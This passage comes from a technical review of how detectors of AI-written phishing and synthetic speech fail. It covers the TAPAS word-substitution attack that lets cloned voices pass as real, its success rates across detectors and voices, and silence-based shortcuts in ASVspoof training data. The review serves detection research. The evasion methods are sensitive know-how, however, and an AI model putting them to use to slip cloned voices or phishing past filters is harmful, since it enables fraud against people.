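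The choice of language model also affected the results, even with the same prompts and procedure. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing written by a DeepSeek model, while an XGBoost-based detector caught 87.8%. A style that gets a message past one filter can be easy for another to detect, so a single cause such as low readability is unlikely to explain all the results.

To look for causes, Chen and colleagues scored the messages for persuasion techniques and for cues such as urgency or requests to log in. After free rewriting, the messages that the two best detectors missed contained fewer explicit cues than those they caught. Requests to submit information, for example, were 31.5 to 38.7 percentage points less common in the missed messages. According to the review, these are associations, not causes. Some labels may also be wrong, because a rewritten message that no longer asks for anything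 may no longer be phishing, although a request can remain in words that the cue list does not cover.

Like Afane and colleagues, Chen and colleagues did not measure the perplexity or readability of the messages in this comparison. *PEEK*, an earlier paper from the same group (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), uses perplexity to grade the fluency of generated emails, not to explain detectors' decisions. To test whether either measure explains missed phishing, researchers would have to compare missed and caught versions of a message that make the same request but differ in perplexity or readability.

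## Speech deepfake detectors: changing words in the transcript

Unlike filters for false news and phishing, which process text, a detector of synthetic speech usually receives only a recording. Yet changing one word of the transcript can change its decision. A text-to-speech program uses the transcript to determine which sounds to produce, how long to hold them, where to pause and how to vary the pitch. It regenerates the whole sentence when a word changes, so the timing and pitch of the surrounding words can change too.

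Nguyen and Le (2025), in *Turing's Echo*, give an example using the text-to-speech program Kokoro and the detector AASIST-2. When Kokoro read a sentence about a man who was "particularly happy" with the size of a gallery, AASIST-2 gave an 82.8% probability that the voice was synthetic. Changing "particularly" to "especially" and keeping the same voice lowered the probability to 0.9%.

### From a word to a score

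Detectors rely on different parts of a recording, so a change of wording can affect one and not another. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) trained three detectors on the same data and located the moments in 100 recordings that contributed most to each score. A version of AASIST relied mostly on silence and background noise. CA-MHFA relied on short speech sounds, especially "s" and other fricatives (sounds made by forcing air through a narrow gap). SLS relied on word boundaries and missing frequencies.

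Replacing a word with a synonym can change all of these. "Physician" contains three fricatives and "doctor" has none, and the two words begin and end with different sounds, which affects how they join the words around them.

To check whether the detectors relied on pauses, Staněk and colleagues made the pauses in every recording resemble those in real speech. With its threshold unchanged, AASIST accepted 99.99% of synthetic recordings as real, up from 4%. The share rose from 4% to 47% for SLS, but only from 5.3% to 5.5% for CA-MHFA. AASIST's scores still separated real from synthetic recordings almost as well as before, so a new threshold would have restored most of its accuracy.

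That study did not change any transcripts, so it shows ways wording could affect the score but not which one an attack uses. How wording affects the score probably also depends on the voice. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) analysed one detector sound by sound and found that the patterns varied with the speaker and the synthesis method.

### The transcript attack

Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat sensitivity as a property of a detector and a synthesiser together. Let $G(T)$ be the recording that synthesiser $G$ makes from transcript $T$ in a fixed voice, and let $F$ be the detector's label for it. The pair is sensitive at $T$ if there is another transcript $T'$ such that

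$$F(G(T'))\neq F(G(T))\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{sim}(T,T')\ge\delta$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity of meaning and $\delta$ is the lowest similarity allowed. Only the words differ between the two recordings, at least by design.

The TAPAS attack adapts four word-substitution methods from text classification: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and BertAttack. The last two take their replacements from a masked language model. TAPAS finds the words that most affect the detector's score, tries replacements, and keeps those that make the recording seem more human to the detector and pass checks on similarity and part of speech. Each attempt requires a new recording and a new score.

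The main experiment tested every combination of three open-source detectors, nine synthetic voices and the four methods, for a total of 108 tests. Besides AASIST-2, the detectors were RawNet-2, which works directly on the sound wave, and CLAD, which its developers trained to withstand noise and other acoustic changes. Five of the voices were celebrity clones or came from the F5 synthesiser, and the other four were an American man and woman and a British man and woman.

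### Results for the open-source detectors

Randomly replacing one word with a synonym in the 1,439 transcripts changed the decision in at most 5.7% of cases. Replacements found by search changed it far more often, partly because the search gets many attempts. It used an average of 58 to 67 queries per transcript, including about eleven, roughly one per word, to rank the words.

The table gives TextFooler's success rate for each pair, with the share of unaltered synthetic recordings that the detector caught in brackets:

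| Voice | AASIST-2 | CLAD | RawNet-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (clone) | 78.6% (85.5) | 53.6% (99.0) | 14.5% (99.8) |
| Elon Musk (clone) | 28.3% (98.0) | 48.5% (98.5) | 0.2% (100.0) |
| Oprah Winfrey (clone) | 27.3% (98.9) | 0.0% (99.7) | 12.9% (95.8) |
| Taylor Swift (clone) | 92.0% (94.4) | 93.1% (95.1) | 18.1% (99.7) |
| F5, male | 64.0% (88.5) | 97.7% (93.2) | 21.9% (99.4) |
| American woman | 84.9% (92.2) | 82.6% (98.3) | 91.6% (83.2) |
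| American man | 81.0% (90.4) | 50.1% (99.8) | 0.0% (100.0) |
| British woman | 86.5% (92.4) | 52.3% (97.7) | 51.2% (92.4) |
| British man | 77.0% (95.1) | 70.2% (96.9) | 0.4% (100.0) |

The result depends on both the detector and the voice. RawNet-2 was the most robust detector on average, but the attack succeeded against it on 91.6% of the American woman's recordings and on none of the American man's. CLAD never failed on Winfrey's voice and almost always failed on the F5 voice. Across all four methods, the success rate exceeded 60% in 34 of the 108 tests and stayed below 1% in 15.

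One of those 34 results, the 100% success rate of PWWS against CLAD with the American man's voice, is doubtful. The published tables list CLAD's accuracy before that attack as 34%, compared with 99.8% before the other three attacks. Accuracy before an attack cannot depend on which attack follows, so that run probably went wrong or covered different recordings.

Accuracy before the attack predicts much of the variation. In the eight pairs where the detector caught more than 99% of the unaltered recordings, TextFooler succeeded 13% of the time on average. In the nine pairs where the detector caught less than 95%, the average was 81%. The success rate excludes recordings that the detector missed before the attack, so those errors do not inflate it. The most likely reason is that a detector that misses some of a voice's recordings gives many others scores close to the threshold. CLAD with the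 American man's voice is an exception. It caught 99.8% of the unaltered recordings, but the attack still succeeded on half.

The speaker's sex predicts the attack's success less reliably. The attack worked better on the woman's voice in five of the six comparisons between a man and a woman with the same accent, but it did poorly on Winfrey's. *SCDF* (2025), a study of bias across speaker groups, found that the detectors it tested made fewer errors on female speakers than on male ones.

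The success rate also depends on the substitution method. Averaged over the 27 pairs, TextFooler succeeded 51% of the time, BertAttack 47% and BAE 38%. PWWS averaged 30%, excluding the doubtful run. TextFooler also changed the original meaning the most, with an average similarity score of 88 out of 100, against 93.5 for PWWS. Some of its advantage may therefore come from looser replacements.

### Commercial detectors and the threshold

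The accuracy of one commercial detector, which the team calls API-A, fell from 95% to 32% with one synthesiser. Each commercial test used only 100 recordings, so the sampling range for the 32% figure is about 24% to 42%. The drop is much too large to be chance, but small differences between synthesisers would mean little.

The published paper's abstract gives the starting accuracy as 100%, but the results table gives 95%. The error has little effect, because a starting accuracy of 100% would make the success rate 68% instead of 66%.

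The second commercial detector, API-B, barely changed under attack. But on VoiceWukong, a dataset of real and synthetic speech, it labelled 72% of the real recordings as synthetic. A detector that labels most recordings as synthetic is hard to switch to the "real" label, so API-B's stability isn't evidence that it handles wording well. API-A wrongly flagged 37% of the real recordings and missed 22.5% of the synthetic ones.

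In a simulated romance scam with a cloned celebrity voice, changing a few words per line raised API-A's estimated probability that the speaker was human from under 1% to between 58% and 90%.

Moving the threshold would not undo the attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested this for AASIST-2 and Kokoro using the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of synthetic speech a detector misses equals the share of real speech it wrongly flags. It rose from 32.7% for the original recordings to 42.9% for the altered ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

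With an equal error rate of 32.7%, any threshold that catches 90% of the synthetic recordings must also flag about a third or more of the real ones. That is too many false alarms for practical use, even without an attack. The main tables report accuracy only on synthetic speech, so they don't show how often the detector flags real speech.

The way the team prepared the open-source detectors may have contributed. The team adjusted the detectors' internal averages on a small separate sample until accuracy exceeded 90%, rather than retraining them for each synthesiser. They reasonably argue that nobody could retrain a detector for every voice in the world. Still, this kind of adjustment could leave many recordings near the threshold, and a detector trained on a synthesiser's output might be harder to fool.

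### Meaning, chance and listeners

Embedding similarity is a weak check on meaning because it stays high even after bad replacements. On their project page, Nguyen and colleagues say that altered wording can be slightly unnatural or ungrammatical. Poor synonyms weaken the claims that the changes were subtle and that an attacker could get the same message across. They do not invalidate the count of detector errors, because machine-generated speech is synthetic whatever the sentence means.

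Whether people would notice the word changes is unknown. Nguyen and colleagues state in their paper's checklist that they used no human annotators or subjects. *Turing's Echo*, a game in which people compete with a program to fool AASIST-2 by rewording sentences, could have supplied some evidence, but the paper describing it reports no players' results.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a listening study with 1,768 participants, suggests that people would not reliably recognize a synthetic voice by its sound. Participants were typically right about two thirds of the time, and they did worse on real recordings than on most kinds of synthetic speech. The study did not test odd wording, which could make a listener suspicious even if the voice sounded perfect.

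Chance may explain some successes. F5 starts each recording from random noise, so unless the random seed is fixed, the same sentence can sound slightly different on every run. A search with sixty attempts could then find a recording that passes partly by luck, even if the new word has little effect. One could measure this by synthesising the unchanged transcript sixty times and counting how often the decision changes. The random one-word swaps are a partial check, because they include the same variation and rarely changed the decision, but they used only one attempt per transcript.

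An attacker also needs the detector's score after each attempt, so a commercial service could make the attack harder by returning only a label or limiting repeated queries about similar recordings. Time is not an obstacle, since the search took 11 to 84 seconds per transcript, depending on the synthesiser.

The experiment measured only errors in which synthetic speech was mistaken for real speech. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test real speakers, such as non-native speakers who stutter or choose a wrong word. If wording can make a synthetic voice seem human, it might also make a person seem synthetic, and the person would have no reason to try another phrase. Detectors can also mislabel real speech for reasons unrelated to the speaker. In *AUDDT* (2025), a detector labelled 82% of real recordings fake after speech-enhancement software had cleaned them up.

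### Audio language models

The closest follow-up, by Nguyen, Fleming and Le (2026) in *SARA*, shares two authors with the original experiment, so it extends the result but is not an independent replication. The team applied TAPAS to five open audio language models, which take a recording and answer in text. They had fine-tuned the models to give reasons about features such as pitch, pauses and breathing before reaching a verdict. Changes to the transcript succeeded in 61.7% of cases on average, compared with 47.4% for acoustic changes such as background noise or altered pitch.

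That comparison does not show that detectors are more sensitive to words than to noise. The transcript attack searches for wording that fools the detector, while the acoustic changes follow set protocols. Stronger noise might have fooled it more often.

Nguyen, Fleming and Le measured how often the models' stated reasons supported their verdicts. This fell by 14.2% on average after attacks that changed the acoustics, but by only 3.9% after attacks that changed the transcript. A model fooled by new wording usually gave reasons that fitted its wrong answer, which makes the error harder for a reviewer to spot. The reasons may have little to do with the sound, because the best model answered only 49.4% of the questions correctly on a separate test of acoustic properties.

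### Evidence from spoken content

An experiment that changed the training instead of the transcripts provides independent evidence that detectors use the words of a recording. In *Linguistic Bias Mitigation for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal*, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on ASVspoof 5, a newer dataset than ASVspoof 2019, while trying to remove information about what the speaker said.

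They first trained a separate model to recognise which of about 10,300 phrases a recording contained. They then trained the detector to tell real from synthetic speech and to form an internal representation that was useless for reproducing the phrase model's output. To keep this training from also removing useful acoustic cues, they added a bottleneck that limits how much information passes through the part of the network dealing with phrases.

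| Version of the detector | Equal error rate over nine other datasets, pooled |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.67% |
| Bottleneck in the detector only | 11.83% |
| Phrase information suppressed | 9.56% |
| Both | 8.72% |

Suppressing phrase information reduced errors on all nine datasets, as expected if the ordinary detector had relied on content that did not carry over from ASVspoof 5. But the bottleneck alone also helped, so some of the gain may come from restricting the network in general. The phrase model also takes sound as input, so its output may include timing or accent as well as words. Suppressing an unrelated property in the same way would show how much of the improvement is specific to content.

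Dao and colleagues did not test altered transcripts. Their detector makes fewer errors on unfamiliar datasets, but it might still fail when someone uses a search to choose the words in the transcript.

### Changing the language

Changing the language alters far more than substituting a synonym does, including the set of sounds and the rhythm. *SpeechFake* (2025) trained two detectors on English and Chinese and tested them on 46 languages, using only synthesisers that had appeared in training. Both did worse on unfamiliar languages, particularly French and Hindi early in training. Longer training mostly closed the gap for the detector built on a speech model pretrained on many languages, but the gap remained large for the other. Since the synthesisers were familiar, the language must account for at least some of the errors, although a synthesiser may also produce better speech in some languages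 than in others.

Results are more mixed for detectors of partial deepfakes, in which only part of a recording is synthetic. *HQ-MPSD* (2025) found that systems trained on English did considerably worse on seven other languages. In *SPADE* (2026), which covers 12 languages, moving to a new language raised errors much less than moving to a new synthesiser. This agrees with the transcript experiment, where an attack could almost always work with one synthetic voice and never with another.

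*BabelFake* (2026), a benchmark of videos with speech in five languages, found that no language was consistently harder for detectors, and attributes the variation to each detector's design and training data. *SCDF* found that detectors' results differed significantly between languages on synthetic speech but not on real speech. Detectors may therefore be responding mainly to how well synthesisers handle each language, rather than to the language itself.

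## Whether the training data explain the deepfake detectors' errors

Nguyen and colleagues propose that their transcript attack may succeed because detectors have learned from their training data to respond to what a speaker says. They report that in ASVspoof 2019 the transcripts of spoofed recordings are longer, harder to read and higher in perplexity than those of bona fide recordings, and suggest that this difference between the classes may create the weakness.

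The disparity in the training data would explain the errors most directly if it taught detectors a shortcut. If complex sentences appeared mainly in spoofed recordings, a detector could learn to treat complexity as a sign of synthesis. The evidence for such a shortcut is weak, and some findings point the other way.

### The difference between the transcripts

The bona fide and spoofed recordings probably differ somewhat in wording because of how the organisers built the dataset. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) reports that the training set has 2,580 bona fide recordings from an existing collection of read speech and 22,800 spoofed ones, produced by four text-to-speech programs and two voice-conversion programs. The text-to-speech programs read sentences sampled at random from a text corpus of a similar kind. Voice conversion makes a recording of one person sound like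 another but keeps the words, so it should add little to the difference.

If each program supplied a sixth of the spoofed recordings, and converted speech matched bona fide speech in length, the text-to-speech transcripts would have to be about 2.4 tokens longer than the bona fide ones to produce the overall difference of 1.59 tokens. Measuring the two kinds of spoofed speech separately would show whether the difference comes from the text corpus.

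Nguyen and colleagues tested the differences with t-tests, which estimate how likely chance alone would be to produce a gap at least as large as the one observed between two averages. With this many recordings, a gap of about 0.04 standard deviations is enough for a p-value below 0.05, but it would be almost useless for telling the classes apart. The test also assumes independent observations, so it overstates the evidence if several programs read the same sentences.

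A more basic problem with the perplexity result is that the preprint reports a gap of 27.4 in mean perplexity between the classes, but its own group means differ by at most 4. At least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation. The published version has the same t-tests and group means, so it does not settle which figure is right.

The choice between them matters because a detector could conceivably learn something from a perplexity gap of 27.4, but a gap of 4 would be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation between short sentences. In an eleven-token transcript with a perplexity of 100, perplexity rises by 4 if one token becomes 1.5 times less probable, while a rise of 27.4 requires that token to become about 14 times less probable.

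### What the regression measures

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for features that predict when the attack succeeds. They used logistic regression, which models the odds of success, the probability $p$ divided by $1-p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots$$

Each $x$ is a measured feature, such as the change in perplexity from the original transcript to the altered one. Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The last column shows what such a rise does to a transcript whose chance of success was 50%:

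| Feature | Coefficient | Odds ratio | New chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity | 0.076 | 1.08 | 51.9% |
| Change in readability (towards harder text) | 0.035 | 1.04 | 50.9% |
| Change in tree depth | 0.013 (not significant) | 1.01 | 50.3% |
| Audio-encoder similarity | −0.90 | 0.41 | 28.9% |

The size of these effects depends on what counts as one unit of each feature. If the regression used raw perplexity, a modest synonym swap could multiply the odds of success by almost six. Making one token ten times less probable raises the perplexity of an eleven-token transcript from 100 to about 123, and the coefficient is 0.076 per point. Encoder similarity would then have a much smaller effect. Its whole range, from unrelated to identical, is about one unit, and a fall from 1 to 0.9 would raise the odds by only 9%.

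The coefficients make more sense if the features were standardised, so that one unit is one standard deviation. In that case, perplexity is a very weak predictor. It would have to change by almost twelve standard deviations to match the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in encoder similarity.

If the features were standardised, a coefficient of 0.035 could reach significance at the 5% level only with about 12,500 observations or more. The attack started from 1,439 transcripts, so the regression would have used each one at least about nine times on average, with different detectors, voices or substitution methods. Repeated results for one sentence are not independent, so an ordinary significance test would make the small coefficients look more certain than they are.

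Encoder similarity is the strongest predictor but the least useful as an explanation. It measures how close the vectors that an audio encoder produces for the original and altered recordings are. Detectors compute their scores from vectors of this kind, so a larger change in the vector makes the score more likely to cross the threshold. The coefficient supports the view that the attack works by changing the sound, but it does not show which property of the words changed the sound or where the detector learned to respond to it.

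The researchers also trained proxy models, simpler classifiers that predict a detector's decision from measured features. The best reached an F1 of 76.5%. Unless that F1 is an average over both classes, a model that always predicts the positive class would score the same if that class made up 62% of the cases. Even a good proxy would show only that the features help predict the decision, not that the detector uses them.

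### The shift goes the wrong way

If detectors had learned to associate complex language with spoofed speech, the attack should have succeeded less often when it raised perplexity or reading difficulty. Both coefficients are positive, so it succeeded slightly more often. The detectors became more likely to label altered recordings "bona fide" as the transcripts came to resemble the spoofed ones in the training data.

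Transcript length cannot rescue the explanation, because replacing one word with another leaves the length almost unchanged. The attack barely touches that difference.

The published coefficients do not support the shortcut explanation, but they come from a regression that holds encoder similarity constant. New words change the sound and therefore the encoder's vector, so the coefficient for encoder similarity includes part of their effect. The total effect of perplexity could differ from 0.076 and might even have the opposite sign. A regression without encoder similarity would show whether it does.

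The disparity might also cause errors without a shortcut. Detectors may have learned to recognise synthetic speech only in the kinds of sentence that were synthesised in their training data, and become unreliable on others. But those sentences were the complex ones, so this account also predicts that detectors should catch synthetic speech better when the language is complex.

### How the attack shapes the results

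The weak result for tree depth is little evidence about syntax, because the attack kept each word's part of speech and so barely changed the parse tree. Some of the recorded changes may be parser errors caused by odd word choices. Standardising the feature makes this easy to overlook, because the coefficient then corresponds to a typical change in depth, and the typical change in this experiment was close to zero. An experiment on syntax would need to reorder clauses or switch between active and passive sentences.

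The search also stops as soon as the label changes, which distorts comparisons between successes and failures. Suppose that each replacement raises perplexity by 20 points and has a 30% chance of changing the label, regardless of perplexity, and that the search stops after at most five replacements. Successful transcripts would need 2.3 replacements on average and gain about 46 points, while every failed transcript would gain 100. In a regression, higher perplexity would appear to prevent success, even though it has no effect in this example.

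This bias should lower the perplexity coefficient in the real data. The coefficient is still positive, so the true association may be somewhat stronger than 0.076, which would make "complex means spoofed" even harder to defend. The bias should also make encoder similarity look less important, because failed transcripts have more altered words and probably less similar recordings, but the coefficient for similarity is still strongly negative.

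Nguyen and colleagues already have data without this problem from their random one-word swaps. The highest rate of changed decisions, 5.7%, corresponds to about 82 transcripts, enough for a regression with a few features. If successful random swaps raised perplexity no more than failed ones did, the positive coefficient would probably be a by-product of the search.

### Silence as a better-proven shortcut

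ASVspoof 2019 contains another class disparity, and the evidence that detectors use it is much stronger. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) found that bona fide recordings begin and end with much longer silences than many kinds of spoofed recording. Text-to-speech developers usually trim silence from their training data, so their programs tend to start and stop speaking abruptly.

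The team trained a small neural network on only the length of each recording's opening silence, to measure how well it distinguishes fake speech from real speech. The network's equal error rate was 15.1% on the evaluation set, where guessing would give 50%. On the development set it was 31.1%, because fewer of the synthesis methods there differ clearly from real speech in their silences. The network also did well in early results on ASVspoof 2021, with error rates of 19.9% and 17.4% on two of the three tasks.

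A rough calculation from these figures shows that transcript length must be a much weaker cue than silence. If a feature is normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, an equal error rate of 15.1% requires the class averages to be about two standard deviations apart. A difference of 1.59 tokens would be that large only if transcript lengths had a standard deviation of about 0.8 tokens, and sentences vary far more than that.

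Like a hypothesis-only classifier in entailment research, the silence-only network shows only that the cue exists. To find out whether ordinary detectors use it, Müller and colleagues trained three types of neural network on full recordings and on recordings with the opening and closing silences removed. The development set uses the same synthesis methods as the training set, while most of the methods in the evaluation set are new. These are the equal error rates:

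| Network | Familiar methods, silence kept → trimmed | Mostly new methods, silence kept → trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 7.1% → 8.8% | 5.9% → 27.2% |
| CNN | 0.2% → 0.7% | 7.5% → 26.3% |
| LSTM | 0.8% → 6.2% | 8.3% → 27.3% |

Using random 2.4-second slices, which often miss the opening silence, also raised the error rates on mostly new methods to between 19% and 25%. In another test, the LSTM was trained on full recordings and evaluated on trimmed ones, and its error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. The error rate of RawNet-2, one of the detectors that Nguyen and colleagues later attacked, rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when it was trained without silence. These last two increases are 381% and 329%, though Müller and colleagues describe them as about 500%.

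The team also gave the three networks the length of the silence as an extra input, but this did not improve the results. The team suspects the networks could already measure that length from the audio.

The table's two columns complicate the conclusion because, without silence, the CNN still caught familiar synthesis methods almost perfectly, using other cues that failed on new methods. The silence cue carried over better because many synthesisers handle silence in the same way. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) similarly reports that retraining on speech without silence greatly reduced errors on the development set, but the detectors still performed poorly on unknown methods. Removing silence therefore showed how much the detectors had depended on it, but did not give them a better way to recognise synthetic speech.

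Trimming also removes legitimate evidence. Müller and colleagues note that silence in a real recording contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesiser may not imitate well. The higher error after trimming reflects the loss of both this evidence and the duration cue, so only the single-number network isolates the effect of duration.

The organisers of ASVspoof 2021 ran a similar check on other people's detectors. According to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), they included hidden test sets from which they had removed all stretches without speech. The best systems did worse on these sets, especially on text-to-speech. Detectors other than the networks Müller and colleagues had built therefore also depended on silence.

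*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) shows that the length of silences is a much stronger cue for some synthesisers than for others. A control detector that responds only to this cue gave very strong evidence of synthesis for one text-to-speech method on which the other detectors had been weak, but almost none for some other methods. A detector with a good average score may therefore be recognising one program's pauses.

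### Showing that a detector uses a disparity

In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) give two conditions for this kind of shortcut. The feature must be associated with the label in the training data, and the detector's internal representation must depend on the feature. Dataset statistics can establish only the first condition.

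They tested the second, in the case of silence, by adding four seconds of silence to spoofed recordings. They measured detection cost, a weighted sum of missed spoofs and false alarms. For a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 with ordinary noise augmentation, silence at the end multiplied the cost by about 45, and silence at the beginning by about 65.

The test with silence at the beginning may be flawed. The detector accepts about 4.04 seconds of sound, so if the evaluation kept the start of each padded recording, almost no speech remained. A detector that received only silence would fail for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. The test with silence at the end is better evidence because it leaves the speech in place.

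Training that included randomly trimmed silences made a second detector much less sensitive to added silence. Its cost rose by only 39% when silence was added to the end of the recordings. But its cost was already 0.203 on unaltered recordings, where the first detector's was 0.004. Even with the added silence, the first detector's cost reached only about 0.18, so it still performed better than the second. Rubio and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that this training considerably reduced overall performance.

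Adding the ASVspoof 5 training data to the first detector's training also helped. Silence at the end then multiplied its cost by five instead of 45, although silence at the beginning still multiplied it by almost 17. Rubio and colleagues emphasise that more data did not solve the problem, because the new recordings contained the same imbalance. Their figures support this, but also show that the detector became much less sensitive to silence.

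There is some evidence that the ASVspoof 2019 transcripts meet the first condition, though it is strongest for length and doubtful for perplexity. The attack shows that detectors respond to changed wording, but not that they respond to complexity in the direction they would have learned from the training data. Silence could be part of the explanation, because a new word can change the pauses around it and at least one version of AASIST relies heavily on silence. Repeating the attack with matching pause lengths in both recordings would show how many of its successes depend on changes in the pauses.

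### A shortcut based on particular words

The detectors might have learned to recognise particular words or sentences instead of complexity. This would avoid the problem with the sign, because a rare synonym could happen to be typical of bona fide recordings even though complex sentences in general are not.

ASVspoof 5 has a disparity of this kind. Dao and colleagues sorted its training recordings into 32 clusters by spoken content. Most clusters contained only spoofed speech, while the bona fide recordings were concentrated in a few. Eight text-to-speech programs produced the spoofed training speech. For one randomly chosen speaker, the spoofed recordings formed groups of eight, each apparently containing the same sentence read once by every program. A detector could learn to label such sentences as spoofed without learning anything about how synthetic speech sounds.

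Their detector, which they trained to ignore spoken content, had an equal error rate of 5.3% on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set. The four leading entries in the ASVspoof 5 challenge had lower error rates on that set, from 3.3% to 4.3%. But on ASVspoof 2019 their error rates were 16.3% to 26.6%, compared with 4.1% for the detector trained to ignore content. The challenge entries would show this pattern if they relied on content specific to the ASVspoof 5 data, but the systems also differ in many other ways.

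An easy test for ASVspoof 2019 would be to train a classifier on the transcripts alone, using the dataset's labels. This would show how well the words predict "spoofed", just as the single-number network showed how well silence does. Researchers could then give the classifier the original and altered transcripts from the attack. If successful swaps lowered its "spoofed" score more than failed ones did, the detectors could have learned the same associations between words and labels. If the classifier could not tell the classes apart, a detector would have little to learn from the wording.

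### Retraining on matched transcripts

Nguyen and colleagues do not retrain any detectors in their preprint, though retraining would be the most direct test of their explanation. In a matched training set, the synthetic and real recordings would contain the same sentences, so nothing in the transcript could predict the label. *LJ-Spoof* (2026) describes a dataset with some of the necessary material. Its synthetic recordings use both the scripts of the real recordings and newly generated texts, so that detectors do not learn only from the words originally spoken.

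The comparison would need a control, because new recordings can differ from the originals in quality, loudness and silences as well as words. The same synthesisers should therefore also produce an unmatched set of equal size, with the same distribution of silences. Researchers would train each detector several times on each set, choose thresholds that wrongly flag the same share of real speech, and rerun the transcript attack. If those shares differed, a detector could appear more robust merely because it called more recordings spoofed.

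If the attack succeeded much less often after matched training, that would suggest the transcripts contribute to the errors. It would not show whether perplexity, length or particular words were responsible, because matching removes all of these differences at once. If the attack's success did not drop, the remaining possible causes would include the pretrained encoder, the adjustment to each voice and the way the synthesiser pronounces the new word.

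A third training set could test complexity more specifically by reversing the disparity, giving the synthesisers simple sentences and the human speakers complex ones. If detectors learn the association from their training data, more complex wording should push their scores towards "bona fide" after this training and towards "spoofed" after training on the original disparity. If it pushed the scores towards "bona fide" in both cases, the disparity in complexity would not determine the direction of the errors.
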